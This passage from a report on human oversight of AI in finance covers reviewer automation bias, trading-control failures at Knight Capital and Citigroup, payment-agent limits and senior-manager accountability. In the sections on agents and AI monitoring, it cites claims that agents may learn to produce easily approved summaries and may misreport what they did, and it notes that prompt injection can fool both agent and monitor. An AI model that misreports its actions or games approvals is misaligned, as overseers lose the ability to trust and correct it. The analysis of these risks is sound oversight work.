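- Skill depends on experience and on understanding the system. Some staff called their system AI, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules, and even experts overestimated what it could do.
- Authority depends on how much freedom the analyst has and on what happens after a mistake. Staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation.

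Pay and promotion also affect reviewers' decisions. An analyst has a reason to be cautious if their bonus depends on accurate forecasts, but a reason to approve loans if it depends on the total amount lent.

Experience helps staff find problems quickly, but it can also mislead them. An adviser complained that colleagues sometimes turned down a sound business because the bank had once lost money on another company in the same sector.

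The study explains what gives staff influence, but it doesn't count the errors they catch or cause. Most interviewees valued human judgment highly, which might be expected because they make a living from it.

### Which remedies work?

The best-tested remedy is telling reviewers the right answer soon after they decide. Others have also helped in experiments, though mostly outside finance:

| Remedy | Where researchers tested it | Effect |
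|---|---|---|
| Feedback on correct answers | Dot-guessing and quiz experiments | Better guesses, and less trust in a consistently wrong adviser |
| Explaining how the system works | Dot-guessing and FCA experiments | No better guesses, and more missed errors of logic in the FCA's test |
| Training with examples of failure | Study of industrial process control | Less automation bias |
| Separate ratings instead of one overall score | Hiring study | Some improvement |
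| Reminding people that they are responsible | The same hiring study | No improvement |

The process-control result comes from the EDPS and the hiring results from BrainFacts. The hiring study suggests that a bank can't make its reviewers more alert just by telling them the decision is theirs.

The EDPS also recommends planting test errors. Airport security systems insert pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then immediately show the screener whether they caught them. A bank could similarly mix in invented loan applications with wrong recommendations, as long as it removed them before they affected its accounts. Planting four a day among 400 would be enough to keep a reviewer looking, even if real errors appeared only once every 25 days. It would also give reviewers the quick feedback that lending lacks. The EDPS gives no figures for how well the method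 works, and planted errors test only the kinds of mistake the bank has thought of.

Second opinions, which the EDPS also suggests, involve a trade-off between catching errors and preserving sound recommendations. Suppose two reviewers work independently, and each catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of sound recommendations. If either can override the system, together they catch 84% of errors but wrongly override nearly 6% of sound recommendations. If both must agree to override it, they wrongly override fewer than 0.1% but catch only 36% of errors. Real reviewers often make the same mistakes, so the gain from adding a second one is usually smaller.

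Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the system's. According to the EDPS, some radiology departments encourage this and it can reduce automation bias, but it takes longer than checking a recommendation, so it suits a lower caseload. If the bank gave the reviewer 200 files a day instead of 400, the reviewer would have 144 seconds for each file, but the bank would need twice as many reviewers. The EDPS wants reviewers to have enough time but doesn't estimate how many more errors they would catch.

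### What a low override rate means

Police officers using a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to an audit cited by the EDPS. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the officers trusted the system too much or the system was right about 95% of the time.

The same problem arises when a bank tracks override rates, as Deloitte suggests. Suppose two banks each review 10,000 recommendations, and reviewers at both override 1% of them:

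| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 110 | 500 |
| Errors that reviewers corrected | 99 | 90 |
| Sound recommendations that reviewers overrode | 1 | 10 |
| Total overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers missed | 11 | 410 |

Reviewers catch 90% of the errors made by Bank A's good model, but only 18% of those made by Bank B's worse model.

Each bank could estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by having experienced staff decide 500 randomly chosen accepted recommendations again, without seeing the model's answer or the first reviewer's. If these staff were always right, they would find about one error at Bank A and 21 at Bank B. As a separate check, each bank could plant 50 errors, of which Bank A's reviewers should catch about 45 and Bank B's about 9.

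A bank can also test whether reviewers think for themselves by giving two groups the same old files with opposite recommendations. If one group approves most of the applicants and the other refuses most of them, the reviewers are following the system instead of reading the files. Records of how long reviewers spend on each file and which documents they open are supporting evidence. A target for the number of overrides would not help, because reviewers could meet it by overriding sound recommendations.

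None of these checks shows whether review improves the final result. To find out, Walter proposes comparing actual outcomes under human oversight with those the system would have produced alone. In The Parliament Magazine, Walter also calls for randomised trials of oversight for each high-risk use of AI, and says a system should not be used in its current form if oversight can't correct its biases. A trial is harder in lending, because the bank may have to wait a year or more to see whether borrowers repay. Rereading 500 files at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks' work for one person.

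## What can people supervise when AI acts in seconds?

A reviewer with 72 seconds per file can at least look at each decision before it takes effect. Some systems act too fast even for that. If a bank's AI agent makes 50 payments a minute and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one, the bank would need 25 reviewers working without a break.

Trading software acts so fast that a price may be gone before anyone has read the order. An instant payment reaches the recipient within seconds, so a bank cannot hold every one for approval and still offer instant payments. Long tasks cause a different problem. An agent that works alone for three hours may take hundreds of small steps, few of them urgent. A person who has to approve each step saves little time by using the agent, and will probably stop reading the requests.

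Firms therefore supervise fast systems mostly by setting limits beforehand, using software to block anything outside those limits, watching the system as it runs, keeping a way to stop it, and reviewing afterwards what it did. Trading firms have long done this, and official investigations have documented two of their failures in detail. Both predate today's AI. One involved software that followed fixed rules, and the other began with a typing error, but in both, software carried out a mistake faster than people could work out what was happening.

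### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital made unintended trades for 45 minutes, which eventually cost it more than $460 million. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a piece of old code caused the trades. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split each large order into small ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician had installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders reactivated it. The old code had originally stopped trading when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered the stop, and nobody had tested the code since. The server therefore kept trading on orders it had already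 filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one account when the market opened. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones had come from. The router stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old code too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system.

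By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It had set a $2 million limit for the account, but no software enforced it. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million within the first second, and an automatic block at that limit would have ended the incident almost immediately.

People could still have prevented the loss before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC also found that a second technician could have prevented the incident by checking the installation. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

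### Citigroup in London, 2022

Citigroup had more automatic controls than Knight, and they stopped most of a much larger mistake. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field and created a basket worth $444 billion.

The order system had hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and soft warnings, which a trader can dismiss. It put both in one pop-up window, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms. The basket produced 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks. The window showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss all the soft warnings without scrolling down. A second window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion,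 and the trader clicked "OK".

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the value at each stage:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader created by mistake | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped | $248 billion |
| Orders that reached the trading algorithm, after it rejected seven | $189 billion |
| Orders the algorithm's own controls later suspended | $163 billion |
| Shares sold | $1.4 billion |

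The algorithm was also designed to sell slowly, over the course of the day. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10, 14 minutes after placing them. By then an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%, and the firm lost $48 million.

The teams monitoring for such errors didn't help. One team was covering for absent colleagues and failed to act on 284 alerts. Another saw only eight of the alerts it should have seen because its software had filtered out the rest. That team sent an email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

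The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million according to the Bank of England. Both regulators stressed that the London desk lacked a hard block on a basket's total value, which would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013.

### What trading rules require

The EU and US rules on automated trading rely on the same basic controls. The EU's rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The main American rule is the SEC's market access rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, later suggested additional practices in its *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices*.

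| Control | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders | Price, value and volume limits, and a cap on messages | Credit or capital thresholds, and blocks on orders with the wrong price or size |
| Repeated orders | Software disables a strategy after a set number of repetitions, until a designated employee turns it back on | Blocks on orders that look like duplicates |
| Live monitoring | The trader and an independent risk team both watch, with alerts within five seconds | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades |
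| Stopping | The firm must be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | FINRA suggests a way to disable an algorithm in few steps |
| Review | Yearly self-assessment | Yearly review, and certification by the chief executive |

The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that American brokers can rely on manual checks alone only for an order that people handle entirely by hand, such as one that a floor broker takes by phone and writes on a paper ticket. If carrying out the trade involves any electronic system, the broker must use automated controls.

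The EU rules give people a role when software blocks an order. The firm may still send the order, but only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have checked it and a designated person has authorised it. EU rules for trading venues also require exchanges to limit how many orders each member sends per second and to be able to cancel a member's orders.

In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates market supervision in the EU, issued non-binding guidance that reads like a response to both cases. Under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a limit that a trader can override doesn't count as a hard block. ESMA recommends that dismissing a soft block should take some effort, such as entering the order again. It also expects firms to compare the running total of small orders with the large order they came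 from, the kind of check that would have stopped Knight's router.

### How much can go wrong before someone stops it?

The same controls can limit the damage from the bank's payment agent. Suppose the agent malfunctions and staff halt it after four minutes. At 50 payments a minute, it can have made at most 200 payments. If the payment system rejects anything above £500, no more than £100,000 is exposed:

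maximum exposure = payments per minute × minutes until the halt × cap per payment

The cap and the reaction time each change the result in direct proportion:

| Time until the halt | £100 cap | £500 cap | £2,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (50 payments) | £5,000 | £25,000 | £100,000 |
| 4 minutes (200 payments) | £20,000 | £100,000 | £400,000 |
| 10 minutes (500 payments) | £50,000 | £250,000 | £1,000,000 |

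The bank chooses the cap, but it can only estimate the reaction time, because someone has to notice the problem, decide that it is serious and find the right control. With the £500 cap, a reaction as slow as Citigroup's 14 minutes would put £350,000 at risk, and one as slow as Knight's 45 minutes would put £1,125,000 at risk.

Lowering the cap gives reviewers more work, because they must handle every payment above it. If a tenth of the bank's payments exceed £500, a £500 cap sends reviewers five payments a minute, enough to occupy two or three people. If half exceed £100, a £100 cap sends them 25 a minute, enough to occupy twelve or thirteen.

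The bank can also limit the total the agent pays out. Suppose the agent normally pays out about £7,500 a minute, and the payment system disables it once it has paid £50,000 within five minutes. A fault that produced only £500 payments would reach that limit after two minutes. Exposure would then be £50,000 whether staff reacted in four minutes or 45.

Such limits catch unusually large or frequent errors. If the agent pays ordinary amounts to the wrong people, it never reaches either limit. At £7,500 a minute, eight hours of such payments would total £3.6 million. The bank could catch these payments by having software continuously compare them with invoices, or by having people examine a sample every hour.

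A stopping function also can't undo completed transactions. The EU's version cancels unfilled orders, but the firm keeps the trades it has made. If staff halt the payment agent after four minutes, they still have to try to recover as many as 200 payments.

### AI agents in banking in 2026

Trading firms have gone furthest in letting AI act without approval. According to ESMA, some use techniques such as reinforcement learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often "with no human intervention". The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class this use of AI as high-risk, so its oversight duty doesn't apply, but the trading rules still apply. ESMA wants firms to take AI-generated signals into account when they set their limits.

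Elsewhere in finance, few firms still use agents that act with limited real-time human involvement. In the British survey described earlier, 2% did. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported in July that JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, planned to deploy agents later in 2026 that could work for hours without human intervention. The plan isn't evidence of how such agents perform.

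Tolomia, citing Reuters, writes that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI in every routine bank examination. Besides the questions described earlier about kill switches and the authority to intervene, examiners ask for a backup plan and a way to separate the bank from a supplier whose system is compromised.

These questions are sensible, because Knight would have struggled to answer several of them. But a switch is less useful if nobody has decided when to use it. For example, the bank could require the employee on duty to halt the payment agent if more than ten payments in a minute go to new recipients, even if the cause is unknown. An agent that works for hours probably needs stricter rules than one that drafts letters, in line with the OCC's risk tiers.

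Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause new problems. Suppose an agent is moving a customer's regular payments to a new account. If staff halt it after it has cancelled the old rent payment but before it has set up the new one, the rent goes unpaid. The EU's trading rules address a similar problem by requiring firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. A bank could have its agent set up each new payment before cancelling the old one, so that a halt at any point leaves at least one in place. The bank would then have to make sure the rent wasn't paid twice.

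FINRA is concerned that AI agents may act without human approval and go beyond what the user intended, and that they lack the "tacit knowledge" of human employees (FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*). For example, an experienced clerk may know that a certain customer always pays in March, although no file mentions it. For later reviews, FINRA describes keeping logs of prompts and outputs and recording which version of a model the firm used, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Without a record of the version, investigators may test a newer model that no longer makes the mistake they are investigating.

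### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents make people worse at supervising them. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than its user can review them, and keeps asking for permission to continue.
2. Users tire of the requests and approve them without paying attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue".
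3. People who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill and the awareness of the situation that they need to step in.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

The first two steps fit the evidence on reviewers' limited attention. The third is a particular problem in emergencies, because a bank whose agent has made all its payments for two years may have nobody left who can make them by hand when the agent stops. The fourth is more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential loop, and a bank that buys its agent from a supplier may not know how the supplier uses the bank's approvals.

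Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper and reports no experiment. Much of the evidence it cites comes from programmers and other users of AI, not from banks. One objection to their argument is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions while it is still working. They partly accept another objection, that better tools would solve the problem, but don't think tools can make up for long shifts or for reviewers who lack the right skills.

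They want firms to define what an agent may do alone and save people's attention for decisions that need judgment, rather than have people approve more. An agent could also finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review. The payment agent might pay known suppliers by itself, ask before paying a new one, and give an employee a list of the day's changes to supplier records. They also suggest having staff regularly do the work without AI so that some people can still take over.

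### Can AI monitor AI?

A common answer is to have another AI system monitor the agent and pass only the exceptions to people. Unlike people, software can keep pace with an agent. The EU already requires trading firms to run automated surveillance for market manipulation, with staff following up the alerts.

Suppose the payment agent makes 3,000 payments an hour and 1% of them are wrong. A monitoring system catches 90% of the wrong payments and also flags 2% of the correct ones. It sends people about 86 payments an hour, of which 27 are wrong, and misses three wrong ones. If each flagged payment takes two minutes to check, three people can handle them, compared with the 25 needed to check everything.

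The result is much worse if the monitor tends to miss the errors the agent makes, for instance because both use the same underlying model or rely on the same faulty supplier record. If the monitor catches only 40% of the errors, it misses 18 an hour. Staff would then receive about 71 alerts an hour instead of 86, which might look like an improvement. They could discover the problem by checking 500 payments that the monitor had passed. They would expect to find about three errors, compared with one at most in a typical sample from the better monitor.

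Monitoring can fail, as it did at Citigroup, where the software hid most of the alerts from the people who needed them. Prompt injection is another risk, since text that deceives the agent may also deceive a monitor that reads it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can give misleading accounts of what they did, so a monitor should check the record of actions as well as the agent's summary. They mention "guardian agents" that could alert users when oversight is weakening as a possibility, but report no test of one.

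Simple checks are often better than a second AI. A payment system can reject a payment above £500 or flag an invoice that has been paid twice without using AI. An AI monitor is more useful for tasks where a fixed rule is hard to write, such as judging whether a supplier's email fits its earlier correspondence. The bank should keep the fixed limits even if it adds an AI monitor, because they work even when both AI systems are wrong.

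People still have to decide how much the bank is willing to lose before the system stops, and which errors are worth catching even if that means more false alarms. They also handle exceptions that depend on facts outside the system, such as whether a supplier really has changed banks, and decide when to restart the system after it stops. If the payment agent reaches its £50,000 limit, there might be a fault, or a customer might be paying annual staff bonuses. Someone should find out which before restarting the agent.

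## Must a person be answerable for what the AI does?

Someone at the bank chose the payment agent's £50,000 limit, and someone decided to let the agent run. If it pays the wrong people for eight hours without ever reaching that limit, customers and supervisors will want to know who was responsible. The argument from accountability is that this has to be a person:

1. When a financial firm harms people, somebody should have to explain what happened, put it right and face a penalty if they were at fault.
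2. Nobody can penalise an AI system. It has no money to pay a fine and no career for a ban to end.
3. A firm can pay fines and compensation, but its shareholders bear much of the cost, while the managers who chose the system may keep their jobs and bonuses.
4. A named person must therefore answer for what the system does.

This reason for oversight applies even to a system that makes fewer mistakes than people do because, unlike the other five, it doesn't depend on anyone catching errors. That is why Prenio and Yong could base their argument on it in 2021.

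The second step is sometimes overstated, because language models can write reasons for a decision and a firm can retrain or withdraw a model that does harm. But withdrawing a model doesn't compensate anyone or discourage the manager who bought it from buying a similar one.

The third step is more open to dispute. A heavy enough fine gives shareholders a reason to dismiss careless managers, so personal liability may add little at a well-run firm. Personal liability matters more when a manager can earn a bonus this year for savings from an AI system whose faults won't appear for three years.

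### The "black box" defence

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021) propose that managers answer for their AI systems' decisions as they do for the actions of their staff. A manager who adopts a system without understanding it would therefore take on the risk. They argue that if the system harmed customers, the manager could not use the defence that nobody could have known what it would do because even its developers can't fully explain it.

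One reason to hold managers answerable for AI is doubt that supervisors can oversee it from outside the firm. A firm knows far more about its own systems than a supervisor does, and those systems depend on data and on each other in ways that are hard to trace. A manager who could lose their career has a strong reason to investigate.

Buckley and colleagues call this putting a human in the loop, though their responsible manager need never see a single loan application. They want regulators to require three tools:

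- Due diligence: before a firm buys or deploys an AI system, it examines what the system does and checks its data for bias, gaps and poor quality.
- Explainability: for as long as the firm uses the system, the responsible manager can explain its functions, limits and risks, at least to regulators.
- Review committees: independent experts from several disciplines advise on the firm's use of AI, but managers and the board remain responsible.

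For example, due diligence might reveal that a credit model gives almost the same score to everyone with a short credit history. The head of lending could then send those applicants to a reviewer from the first day. The paper's example of an effective committee is the ethics board at Axon, which persuaded the company not to put facial recognition in its police body cameras for the time being.

The paper is less clear about what happens when a careful manager's system still fails. It says that managers remain responsible for any harm if a culture of due diligence doesn't develop, but also that evidence of due diligence and explainability will be "key to a personal defence". If such evidence can excuse a manager, a narrower form of the black box defence remains. Managers could still argue that the system was impossible to understand, but they would have to show what they did to try to understand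 it.

### The Senior Managers regime

The UK already has a system of this kind, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. It has applied to banks since 2016, to insurers since 2018 and to many other financial firms since December 2019. Regulators must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities. Senior managers can delegate work, but they must take reasonable steps to choose a suitable person and make sure the person does it.

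The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can act against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a rule breach in their own area, or who breaks the regulators' conduct rules. The conduct rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their area under effective control and compliant with the rules. In either case, a bad result alone doesn't prove that the manager was at fault.

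The regulators have said firms don't need a separate senior manager for AI. The chief operations officer normally answers for technology and the chief risk officer for risk controls. Addleshaw Goddard doubts that other managers could avoid responsibility by pointing to these two. If an AI system decides loan applications, the head of lending also answers for how the system treats applicants.

Drawing on earlier cases about computer systems, the firm suggests that managers should think carefully about why they want an AI tool, know what it depends on, test it, approve it with care and monitor its performance. For the head of lending, this might mean:

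- a written reason for using the model, and a list of the loans it may not decide;
- test results for different groups of applicants, including those with short credit histories;
- a monthly report on defaults, complaints and overrides, with a figure for each that triggers an investigation;
- a named employee who can stop the model at any hour;
- a record of what the manager did when one of these figures looked wrong.

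### An AI tool that fails one customer in twenty

Addleshaw Goddard tests the standard with a hypothetical case. A senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, after advisers warned that it might sometimes behave unexpectedly. The manager's firm takes imperfect precautions. The average time to reach a decision falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases, customers get the same result as before, only faster. In the other 5%, the tool fails badly and causes serious harm.

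The law firm sees strong arguments that this manager is not "personally culpable", but considers the matter arguable under the current rules. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the professional body for British actuaries, argues in *Its Still Not Magic* (2026) that "mostly right" may be good enough for some financial tasks and dangerous for others. A 5% failure rate is a nuisance if the tool sorts letters, but if it refuses valid insurance claims, some people may be unable to repair their homes.

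What the manager did after the launch should also count. Suppose the tool decides 2,000 claims a month and fails 100 customers. A manager who has experienced staff check 200 closed claims each month should see about ten failures in the first batch. A manager who waits six months for complaints will have let the tool harm 600 people. Neither could have predicted which claims would go wrong, but the first took a reasonable step that the second did not.

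### How clear are the rules, and has anyone been punished?

Opinion on the Senior Managers regime has shifted from whether it covers AI to what it requires. In the Bank of England's *FS2/23*, a 2023 summary of consultation responses, respondents considered existing frameworks, including this one, sufficient for the risks of AI. By January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess these risks. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers should have about their AI systems.

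The FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand the AI systems they are accountable for, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). Some people object that it is too burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand. This objection is strongest when a supplier keeps the workings of its product secret, because detailed due diligence may then be unrealistic. Even then, the manager can test the product on the firm's own past cases or decide not to buy it.

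On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice covering governance and accountability, as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) reports. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the examples do little to clarify what regulators expect (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). In November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

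There seems to be no enforcement case yet against a senior manager for failing to oversee AI. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, an article on the company's own website, also found no precedent, though it predates the October guidance. Enforcement may follow, however, as Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers have warned the FCA is ready to act on AI failings it detected at more than 200 firms.

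The nearest precedent is probably an ordinary computer failure. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier involved. A manager who relies on an AI supplier's assurances could face a similar charge.

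### Officials look beyond individual outputs

In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board said that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to control generative AI. They said firms must assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have before the technology arrived. Risk.net reported their position in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*.

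Suppose a bank's AI system picks out complaints from incoming emails and drafts replies, and a reviewer reads every draft. If the system fails to recognise 8% of the complaints, the reviewer could correct every draft perfectly and never learn that those customers were waiting for a reply. A manager responsible for the whole complaints process would have a reason to check a sample of the emails the system had set aside.

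Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, took a similar position in June at a central banking conference in Sintra, Portugal. She said that firms probably can't count on a person to check everything an agent does, and that more sophisticated accountability frameworks might be necessary, Computer Weekly reports. In the same speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she noted that the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. That length roughly triples in a year at the first rate and grows eightfold at the second, so a firm that sets its approval steps once a year may find that they no longer suit what its agents do.

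According to a Bank of England summary of roundtables on AI, firms had themselves said that the rise of agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop.

These officials still support human oversight. In a June consultation, the FSB (2026) proposed 12 sound practices to help boards and senior managers adopt AI responsibly. The practices include accountability frameworks and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The FSB describes them as a menu from which firms could choose.

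### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, then a senior official there, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, describes five roles that people can have as AI systems become more autonomous. The loan examples here are illustrative:

| Role | Division of work | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | An officer has AI summarise bank statements |
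| Collaborator | The person and the AI plan and act together | They work out which documents to request |
| Consultant | The AI recommends and the person decides | An officer decides after seeing a recommended refusal |
| Approver | The AI prepares an action and the person authorises it | An officer releases a payment that an agent has set up |
| Observer | The AI acts within agreed limits and the person monitors outcomes | An employee watches an agent pay out loans |

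Mills expects people in financial firms to move down this table, though few services will become entirely autonomous. He describes observers as people who "step in when systems move outside agreed parameters". An observer is a control only if someone has set the parameters and the observer can see when the system crosses them and has the power to act. He also writes that the change calls for "a clearer account of what human oversight actually involves".

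Mills warns that accountability becomes harder to trace as systems become more autonomous, especially when models change over time and firms depend on outside suppliers. Still, no firm that contributed to the review said the Senior Managers regime's accountability model should change. Mills agrees the regime still applies, but says firms and regulators must work out how it operates with more autonomous systems.

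### Does liability help if nobody can predict the system?

The threat of a penalty improves a manager's conduct only if better conduct makes the penalty less likely. With an unpredictable AI system, that depends on whether regulators punish every serious failure or only those where the manager didn't take reasonable steps.

Suppose a penalty, including lost earnings, would cost a manager £1 million. Without extra testing, the AI system has a 5% chance of a serious failure this year. Good testing lowers that chance only to 4%, because most possible failures are unpredictable. Testing for show produces impressive documents but leaves the chance at 5%.

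| Manager's expected penalty | No extra testing | Good testing | Testing for show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators punish every failure | £50,000 | £40,000 | £50,000 |
| Reasonable steps excuse the manager | £50,000 | £0 | £0 if the documents convince the regulator |

If regulators punish every failure, good testing saves the manager only £10,000. The manager still faces an expected penalty of £40,000 despite doing everything possible, which is a good reason to avoid AI altogether. A reasonable-steps rule makes good testing worth £50,000 to the manager. But testing for show is worth just as much if regulators can't tell the difference, and it is probably cheaper. The rule works best when regulators examine what the tests found and what the manager did about it.

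The table assumes that the regulator learns of every failure and acts on it. If it punishes only one manager in ten, all the amounts fall by nine-tenths. Because there is no precedent so far, managers may reasonably think the risk is small.

In response to the problem of unpredictability, Buckley and colleagues argue that a manager who is held responsible has a strong incentive to improve the firm's controls, and that an off switch can limit the harm when a system learns something unexpected. This is persuasive for failures that someone notices quickly, but less so for a credit model that slowly becomes unfair, because nobody would know when to switch it off.

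They also accept that managers may be unwilling to restrict profitable AI, and compare this to how banks kept selling complex investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Personal responsibility doesn't remove the profit motive, but it gives managers something to lose.

Too much liability could also drive thoughtful people away from these jobs, leaving less careful people to fill them. Individual liability might make managers less watchful of one another, since each answers mainly for their own area. The paper therefore suggests combining individual responsibility with some duties that senior managers and the board share. It makes a legal argument about incentives and doesn't measure whether firms with accountable managers have fewer AI failures.

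### Blaming the reviewer

A firm that wants to protect its executives can blame the person who approved the AI's output. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

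A reviewer who approves loans is at serious risk of being blamed for errors. At the rates used earlier, someone who checks 400 decisions a day and catches 60% of the errors still approves about three wrong ones a day, or roughly 700 a year. If one of these later causes a scandal, the reviewer's name will be on the file, but the file probably won't show that the reviewer had 72 seconds per decision, or who set that workload.

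The Senior Managers regime offers some protection against this. A statement of responsibilities identifies the accountable executive before anything goes wrong, and delegating the work to a reviewer doesn't end the executive's duty to make sure the review is effective. The regulators' conduct rules apply to most bank staff, including junior ones, but the FCA considers whether a person's conduct fell below what was reasonable in the circumstances, and a reviewer given 72 seconds per file has a good argument that theirs did not.

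Regulators can also look beyond the person who made the last mistake and examine the firm's controls. After the Citigroup trader's mistake, the FCA and the PRA fined the firm and emphasised that it had no hard block. But a firm can discipline or dismiss a reviewer long before a regulator has worked out what happened.

An executive, like a reviewer, can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. A chief operations officer, for example, may have to answer for a flaw that a supplier's engineers introduced and did not disclose. Executives can usually do more than reviewers to prevent this, because they can refuse to buy the system, negotiate the right to inspect it, or pay for a backup.

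### A signature as a shield

A reviewer with no real influence can be useful to a firm. When a customer complains, the firm can say that an experienced person approved the decision. When a supervisor asks what reasonable steps a manager took, the manager can point to the reviewer. The clerk who approved every refusal did not protect the bank under data protection law, but might still impress a customer or a busy board.

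If the executive answers for the quality of the review, a token reviewer becomes a risk to the executive. The bank's records would show that it gave one person 400 files a day, and a supervisor could ask how many planted errors that person caught. An executive who had never checked this would find it hard to argue that the review was a reasonable step. This works only if supervisors ask for such evidence and don't accept a process chart that merely lists "human review".

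The two jobs call for different powers:

| | Answerable executive | Reviewer of each case |
|---|---|---|
| Decides | Whether and how the firm uses the system | Whether to accept one output |
| Sees | Test results, complaints and totals | One customer's file |
| Can change | The model, supplier, limits and staffing | One decision |
| Should answer for | The process, including the quality of review | The care taken with the time and information available |
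| If the AI acts in seconds | Still accountable | Usually too late |
| If a customer has an unusual problem | Unlikely to hear of it | Can listen and correct the decision |

Holding an executive answerable therefore doesn't require a reviewer on every file. The executive might assign reviewers to doubtful loans but not to routine payments, and would have to defend both choices. But an applicant whose file contains someone else's debt still needs a reviewer, because punishing an executive years later won't get her the loan.

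An executive can also be formally accountable for more AI systems than they have time to oversee. Suppose a large bank makes its chief operations officer answerable for 300 AI systems. Spending half an hour on each every quarter would take 600 hours a year, or about 16 weeks of full-time work. Few chief operations officers could spare that much time, so the bank would do better to divide the systems among the executives whose departments use them and keep the chief operations officer answerable only for the shared technology.
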